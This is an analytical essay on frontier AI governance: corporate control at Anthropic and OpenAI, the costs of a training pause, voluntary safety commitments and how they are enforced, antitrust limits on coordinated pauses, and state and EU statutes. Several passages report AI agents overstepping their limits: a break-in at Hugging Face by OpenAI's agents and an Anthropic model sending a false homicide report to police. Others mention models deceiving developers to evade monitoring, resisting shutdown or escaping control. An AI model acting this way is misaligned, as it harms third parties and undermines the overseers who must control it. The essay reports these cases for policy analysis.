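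These commitments come closer than Anthropic's trust to a duty that puts preventing catastrophe first, because a public official can sue over a breach. But they have weaknesses. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that humanity benefits from getting a powerful model sooner. "Safety and security" could cover nearly every decision about a model or very few. When the new structure took effect, almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the corporation's, although OpenAI promised that within a year at least two people would serve only on the Foundation's. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation is also a large stockholder, so a long delay would cost it money that it means to spend on charity.

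Enforcement depends on two elected attorneys general who have many other duties. Neither employs staff who could judge whether a model is safe, and the commitments do not specify a penalty. If the directors released a model to make money, an attorney general could ask a judge to order them to keep their commitments, but the model would already be public. The threat of legal action would be more useful before release, if the safety committee ordered a halt and the corporation ignored it. That breach would be easy to prove, and a judge could still prevent the harm.

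Private individuals have had much less success in holding OpenAI to its mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had taken his money for a charity and turned it into a business for their own profit. A jury in Oakland rejected his claims in May 2026, reportedly because he had waited too long to sue. If so, the jury did not need to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk was poorly placed to represent the public interest because he also ran a competing AI company, but he was a major donor and could afford the legal fees. Someone who had never donated to OpenAI would have had no claim of this kind.

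### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its full power over the business once. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so. Investors in the business had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

Microsoft offered Altman a job within three days of his removal and said it would hire any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The staff also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

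This is the best evidence available about whether a mission-driven board can overrule a chief executive, and it is discouraging. The directors controlled a legal entity, but the staff could leave for Microsoft, which had the computers they needed. If the directors had held firm, they might have lost nearly everyone who could build the company's products. However, the dispute wasn't a clean test of a safety decision. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. The directors also fired a popular chief executive and gave the staff almost no explanation. A board that instead published an alarming test result and announced a three-month delay to the model would probably have kept more of its employees.

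The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Anthropic's trustees could have the same problem, since they are one step further removed from the lab's work than directors are.

Anthropic's staff have more formal power than OpenAI's had in 2023, through their Class E votes, and at least as much money at stake. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, though employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. A trustee who forced a delay in that period would cut the value of shares that employees could not yet sell. Many employees joined because of the company's mission and might back the trustee anyway, but OpenAI's staff had also joined a company with a mission.

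### What a six-month pause would cost

Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI in 2023 came partly from owning the computers OpenAI used. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from companies that also own its shares, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and has promised to keep paying them for years.

Published totals for these promises range from about $450 billion to almost $900 billion, mainly because they count different things:

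- About $450 billion covers cloud-computing agreements alone, as reported from a draft of the prospectus. Anthropic cannot cancel most of them, and it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion "regardless of actual usage", in the words thezvi quotes.
- About $637 billion is the sum of the prospectus's named contracts with seven suppliers, including the chip designer Broadcom, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.
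- Roughly $800 billion is thezvi's figure for all the computing commitments in the October filing.
- $895.4 billion is the total for purchases and leases of every kind in the amended filing of 2 November, as reported by The Tech Portal. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure.

An earlier press figure of $518 billion was also a partial count. The totals overlap, so adding them together would double-count some commitments. The last total is the broadest and most recent, but not all of it is fixed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) found that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

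Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, or $34.9 billion per half-year if payments are spread evenly. If Anthropic gave SpaceX notice on the first day of a six-month pause, it would save three months' payments, or $3.75 billion, and owe about $31 billion. The actual amount for the first six months may be lower, since payments probably rise as new data centres open.

The effect of a pause on the company depends on whether it only stops training new models or also withdraws its existing models from sale. The table uses third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.96 billion and leaves out salaries and other running costs.

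| Over six months | Stop training, keep selling | Stop training and selling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments due to suppliers | $34.9 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Revenue at the third-quarter rate | $33.9 billion | $0 |
| Shortfall before other costs | $1.0 billion | $34.9 billion |

Anthropic can afford either shortfall. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion from the public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the private sale brought in $26 billion more. The total is about $237 billion, nearly seven times the larger shortfall.

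But Anthropic owes nearly all of the payments to suppliers whether or not it pauses, so they are not really a cost of pausing. Pausing costs it what it would have earned with the computers in that time. In the first case that might be little, since it could use the idle capacity to serve more customers or run safety research, though it would lose ground to its rivals. In the second case it would lose about $34 billion in sales, or 3 per cent of the $1.1 trillion at which the share sale valued it. A company that cared only about its own finances would withdraw its models for six months only if doing so cut its chance of ruin by about three percentage points.

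The commitments matter more over a longer period. After the first year Anthropic still owes about $826 billion, several times what it has in the bank, and it can pay only if its revenue keeps growing very fast. An ordinary software company could stop developing new products, cut its spending and live on existing customers for years. Anthropic has much less room to do this because it has already committed to the spending. A two-year pause could bankrupt it unless suppliers agreed to wait for payment, which would give them a say in when the pause ended, regardless of how the share classes divide control. OpenAI is under similar pressure. In November 2025 Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

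### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus includes warnings about weapons and about models that resist shutdown, and it mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic also tells investors that AI could "destabilize the geopolitical order" and develop beyond what humans can "understand and control". thezvi complains that the prospectus refers to existential risk only a few times and in the passive voice, so that nobody in particular seems to be creating the risk.

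American securities law requires a company to describe its important risks truthfully, but not to reduce them. If Anthropic told investors every year that its products might end civilisation and did nothing to reduce that risk, it could still comply fully with the disclosure rules.

A risk warning can become misleading once the risk has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Alphabet because the company had kept describing security failures as something that might happen after it had discovered one. If Anthropic found that a model had escaped its control and kept warning that this "could" occur, investors could bring a similar claim. They would have to show that the misleading statement cost them money, and any damages would go to them, not to the people the model had harmed. The threat of such a claim still gives the company a reason to report serious incidents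 promptly, because investors now trade its shares every day based on what it says.

Disclosure also reduces directors' legal risk if they slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned investors its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". An investor who bought shares after that warning would find it hard to claim that the company had misled her about the possibility of a delay.

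### Protected from whom?

Anthropic's defenders can argue that, without the Class F share, an activist fund could buy a few per cent of the company during a long delay, tell other investors that OpenAI was taking Anthropic's customers, and campaign to replace the directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors its structure makes an unwanted merger or a campaign to remove directors more difficult. In fact, the structure makes such a campaign close to hopeless. Founder control is not unusual either, since Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that public-benefit status might lead some investors to mark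 them down.

But investors sometimes push for safety over speed. The Straits Times reports that shareholder activists spent years trying to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that the company, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. At Anthropic, the Class F share protects the founders' judgment from investors of either kind, so a pension fund worried about engineered pathogens has no more power than a hedge fund worried about quarterly sales.

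The case for the structure therefore depends on trusting the founders and the trustees. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and not to give in to business or political pressure. There is some reason to believe the founders, since each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of his or her stake. But earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short, and thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone. If Amodei changed his mind about pacing, the people who could overrule him would be his co-founders, directors elected by the founders or the trust, and trustees whom nobody outside the company chose.

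OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California offer a partial remedy because they let someone outside the company object. Anthropic would have trouble copying them. The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because it started as a charity and needed their approval to restructure. Anthropic has always been a business, so it would have to volunteer for similar supervision or wait for a legislature to impose it.

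## When a public promise becomes enforceable

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei made his promise to pace training more specific by saying that Anthropic would move the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei said he would extend it if progress on safety did not satisfy him.

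If Anthropic had broken its public promise by quietly starting training in December, nobody could have sued over the broken promise alone, because a public statement is not usually a contract. A challenger would have needed a law against misleading people and evidence that the company had broken it. The same is true of most promises AI companies have made about catastrophic risk, although California also penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks.

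### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The first version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to products then on sale. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

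Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to state the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below that level. As written, this commitment puts preventing catastrophe ahead of profit, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

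Companies face few consequences for breaking the Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of violating the commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and no government penalised it.

### How well companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 75.6 per cent of the time. The whole team settled the rest.

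| Company | Share of the 30 items met |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Nvidia | 50.0% |
| Apple | 13.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |

Protecting model weights, which matters most for preventing theft of dangerous models, had the lowest score of the eight. Eleven companies scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17 per cent and its results section gives 22.9 per cent. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three items, so the average can be at most 20.8 per cent.

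These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce them. Meta also got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

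The scores also cannot show that signing changed companies' behaviour, because there are no earlier scores to compare them with. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. These grades measure what the companies promised, not whether they kept their promises.

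### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
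2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists what it would have needed to be legally binding. The accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and does not say who qualifies as an independent auditor. The companies need not publish the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not prescribe a testing method either. The accord would also make a poor contract, because the government promises the companies nothing in return. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that companies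 can "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

The accord adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both already had a board committee for safety. Its most useful sentence may be its concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". National Law Review suggests that the accord could matter more as a draft for legislation than as a commitment.

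Some parts of the accord are easy to check, such as whether a company has an outside auditor. If a company falsely tells customers that it has one, it has misstated a fact, and several laws deal with that. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to litigate, because people can honestly disagree about what counts as robust.

### Four ways to enforce a promise

The table lists the main US laws under which a broken promise can lead to a legal case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices deceptive and unfair business practices.

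| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What the company risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive practices (FTC Act) | The FTC | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices | Usually an order, then fines for breaking it |
| Securities fraud | Investors and the securities regulator | A false statement that matters to investors, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that it cost them money | Damages or penalties |
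| Contract | The customer | That the promise was a term of the deal, that the company broke it, and the resulting loss | Damages, often capped |
| California's frontier AI statute | The state attorney general | That the company broke its own safety framework, or made a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it | Up to $1 million per violation |

The FTC has to show that a claim mattered to customers, but not that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. A bank choosing a coding agent cares whether the agent breaks into other people's computers, but it may not care whether the developer would stop training in a future emergency. A promise about the future is also harder to challenge than a statement about the present, because a company that meant what it said and later changed its mind did not lie.

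A company often pays nothing for a first offence. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order over misleading privacy claims and paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking that order. The FTC's main power is therefore to turn a company's loose promise into an enforceable order.

State consumer laws can reach further. In 2002 California's highest court let an activist sue Nike over its claims about conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though he had lost nothing himself. Nike settled for $1.5 million. California's voters have since restricted such suits to people who have lost money or property, so being frightened by an AI model would not be enough to bring one.

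Securities claims can cost companies far more. Massey Energy, whose directors faced the oversight claims described earlier, had told investors that safety came first and published accident rates that the investors said were false. They sued after the mine explosion, and the case settled for $265 million. The published rates helped the investors' case because judges often dismiss a bare statement that "safety is our priority" as too vague to mislead anyone. If a false statement appears in the prospectus, buyers of the shares don't need to prove dishonesty.

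Securities law protects a safety promise only as far as the market values it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the training delay. If the company had secretly gone ahead with training, investors could have sued if the price fell when the truth came out, but not if it rose because they were pleased to get the new model sooner, since they would have lost nothing.

Contracts could protect customers better, but AI companies' standard terms typically limit damages to about what the customer paid in the previous year. A government or a large bank could negotiate stronger terms, such as making the developer's safety framework part of the contract and reserving the right to leave with a refund if the developer weakened it. People who are not customers would still have no claim under the contract.

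### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each. If a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up. A revision in October 2024 added that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones.

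Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause pledge. Anthropic now says it will delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety targets, which it describes as goals rather than hard commitments. A separate part of the policy makes recommendations for the whole industry.

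Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slow to turn safety frameworks into rules for everyone. One company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards on its own, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

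Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had seen a draft and worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A more basic objection is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and the new policy does not require a delay then. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company will seldom have much of a lead.

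Anthropic's argument about rivals has some merit, but the new policy leaves Anthropic to judge whether it is ahead and whether the risk is significant, and its revenue depends on those judgments.

None of the four legal routes offers much against the withdrawal:

- **Deceptive practices.** Anthropic announced the change and explained it. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the old pledge, or had broken it while claiming to follow it.
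- **Securities fraud.** The public first bought shares in November 2026, nine months after the change. Earlier investors would struggle to show a loss, since the company's value had soared.
- **Contract.** A customer would need a contract that included the pledge. A policy on a company's website does not normally become part of one.
- **California's statute.** It lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. After that, the developer has to comply only with the new version.

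A company may generally change its mind openly, except when people have relied on its promise by giving up something they cannot take back. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, a maker of reading products, which had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. Those customers could not take their data back. It is hard to find anyone who relied on Anthropic's pause pledge in this way, except perhaps employees who turned down other jobs because of it.

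The law therefore punishes a company that secretly breaks a strong promise, but not one that never made any. A cautious lawyer will advise a developer to publish "goals" and avoid dates. If withdrawing a promise were always unlawful, companies would promise even less.

A developer that wanted to bind itself could make the promise in an agreement it cannot change alone, such as a contract with a large customer or an agreement with a state attorney general like OpenAI's. Anthropic instead voluntarily delayed its next model in November. The delay is evidence of good intentions, but the company set its length and can decide when it ends.

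### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened an investigation in 2026 that could test some of these ideas. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 30 September 2026) reports that it covers the two AI developers and METR, which both had used to analyse safety incidents. Those incidents include the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and a false report of a homicide that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police.

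On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand for documents that was more than 50 pages long. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. An investigator building a deception case would want both, to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them.

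Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on 4 November that the FTC had brought no case against either company and had given no dates for the testimony. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had said in September that logs showed the AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, the companies will find it harder to argue that nobody was at fault for the incidents.

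A deception case would not fit the Philadelphia incident well, because the police there had not bought anything from Anthropic in reliance on a safety promise. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This power might cover careless safeguards even where a company had promised nothing, though the agency would have to show that consumers were harmed.

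A settlement with the FTC could be more useful than a fine. FTC orders on data security often last twenty years and require regular outside assessments. A similar order could make the accord's voluntary audits compulsory for the companies that signed it, with penalties for each breach.

Relying on the FTC has risks too. Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's task force on AI, and Curi notes that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. If the FTC pursued the developers it disliked, promises would bind some companies and not others. Including METR in the investigation may also make developers warier of sharing records with outsiders, since the FTC could obtain anything they share.

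### Why rivals can't just agree to slow down

The three steps in Amodei's September proposal were the embedded outside evaluators described earlier, coordination between governments and the industry, and international co-operation. Anthropic and OpenAI each committed unilaterally to the first. Embedded evaluators would help to enforce other promises, because they could find out whether a company was following its own framework, but that doesn't oblige or allow them to tell the public.

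Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successors. In the meantime, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

METR estimated in November, after reviewing internal data at Anthropic's invitation, that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic would have to stop improving its models for half of each year to return to its old pace, and a six-week delay is less than a quarter of that time.

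The obvious solution is for the leading developers to slow down together. In June an Anthropic research group raised the possibility of a co-ordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

US law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges are particularly hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 a professional society told the Supreme Court that it barred engineers from competing on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. A company that breaks the law can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses. The Justice Department could decline to prosecute, but it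 could not stop private suits.

EU competition law could also forbid AI developers from agreeing to pause training. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could argue that their agreement would protect people, whereas the carmakers' agreement held back a technology that would have done so. The treaty does allow agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that the restrictions are indispensable and leave real competition. Developers would have to prove that a pause meets all these conditions, even though experts cannot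 measure the danger it is meant to reduce.

Companies have more freedom to share information about security flaws or to write common safety standards, because courts weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. A company may also delay its own model, as Anthropic did. Publicly offering to pause if rivals do the same is riskier. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to signal to a competitor that the two could stop undercutting each other.

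Congress has created a legal waiver like the one Amodei wants, but for other emergencies. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, once the attorney general has found that no less anticompetitive approach would work. Federal officials used section 708 in 2020 so that competitors could co-ordinate supplies of medical equipment. No one has tested whether a pause in AI training would qualify, and a US waiver would not bind the European Commission.

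Any exemption is risky because established developers could use a pause to keep prices high or to write standards that newcomers cannot meet. Critics of Amodei's proposals have raised similar concerns. An exemption would be safer if it covered only training above a set size, expired after a fixed time and required officials to attend the developers' discussions. A government would also have to be willing to grant it, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he rejected pre-emptive regulation.

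US antitrust law protects joint lobbying, so developers can ask for a law together without a waiver. Amodei now says voluntary action by individual companies will not be enough. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let authorities block a dangerous release.

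## Safety duties written into statute

Congress has not passed the law that Amodei wants, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have legislated on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. A company cannot withdraw from these laws as it can from a promise. The state laws mostly require developers to describe what they are doing about those risks, while the European law also lets a regulator require them to do more.

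### The laws so far

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Losses on shares do not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model:

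- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision; or
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. It does not depend on where the victims live, so 51 deaths in Nairobi count as much as 51 in Los Angeles.

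New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day, but its audits start a year later. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

All three states put most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that had raised $10 billion and trained a very powerful model, but sold almost nothing, would not have to publish a safety framework. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released. But the $1 million and $3 million penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would face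 little financial penalty for breaking those rules.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if the computing power used to train it exceeds a tenth of the states' threshold. Its definition of the risk is also broader than the states' and includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

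California added two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies that assess AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
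| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | SB 813 in January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Organisations that audit AI, not developers |
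| Risk covered | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | Same | Large-scale harm in the EU to health, safety, security, rights or society | SB 813 defines none |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and on incidents | Same, plus a statement of ownership | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report incidents | Verifiers report yearly on their methods; auditors register |
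| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | None in SB 813 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for the statement | Attorney general; emergency-management agency for the statement | European Commission | Government Operations Agency |
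| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Loss of designation under SB 813 |

### Disclosing a risk, reducing it, stopping the model

Legislators have mostly required companies to tell people about a danger. A law could also require a company to reduce the danger, or it could let an official stop the model.

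| Law | Duty to disclose | Duty to reduce risk | Power to stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Only as far as the company's own framework promises | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Same | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with outside audits | Same | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | For auditors and verifiers | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, mostly to the regulator | Yes | Yes, for the EU market |

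SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its danger thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside testers. The company chooses its own thresholds. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that gives measurable help with a bioweapon, while another promises only that its managers will "consider" the test results. If both then release models that give such help, the first has broken the law but the second probably hasn't.

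New York requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules that require more reporting. The state can use these provisions to press a company whose framework is vague, but they do not let the office set a maximum level of risk for developers.

The opening findings of both California's and New York's laws say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but neither law imposes a duty to do so. Both legislatures had tried to impose one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act has no such ban. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care and the ability to shut a model down. Governor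 Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement, and Illinois has a similar rule. These rules are weaker than a licensing requirement, since the statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject one on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

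The EU's law is stronger. It requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they have promised in their own policies. Companies that signed the Code have also agreed to define in advance how much risk is acceptable and to go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. They set the limits themselves, but the Commission can demand documents and test the model, and it can require the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

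A recall in Europe would have limited effect, because a developer could leave the EU market and keep selling elsewhere, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also mainly concerns models placed on the European market, so it less clearly covers a model used only inside a laboratory in San Francisco. The state laws are more explicit about internal use. They require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could matter a great deal if companies use unreleased models to build their successors.

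### Which incidents a company must report

The state laws give their officials little to act on until something has gone badly wrong. They list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
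4. a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign spy service copied the weights of an unreleased model but nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have no duty under this list to tell the state. By the time the theft became reportable, officials would have lost their chance to prevent the harm. The EU's Code deals with this better because it treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and gives signatories five days to report it.

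The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also fits the list poorly. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth item could apply. The agents were being tested on hacking rather than deception, which might help a prosecutor. But the prosecutor would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that their conduct revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

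New York and Illinois require developers to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. All three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The public will learn less, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will each publish a yearly summary that doesn't name companies. Keeping details of a new attack from people who might copy it is sensible, but customers and investors will have trouble telling which developer had an accident.

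### Who checks the framework

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to independent verification. From 2028, a large developer must every year hire an auditor who has experience with frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the company. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company must let the auditor see unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes away.

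The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the auditor compares the company's conduct with a framework the company wrote itself, the audit could catch a developer that ran only four of the six safety tests it promised, but would be less useful against one that promised two easy tests and ran them.

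The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Financial auditing works the same way, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Illinois bans the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor can still have an incentive to please the company in order to be hired again.

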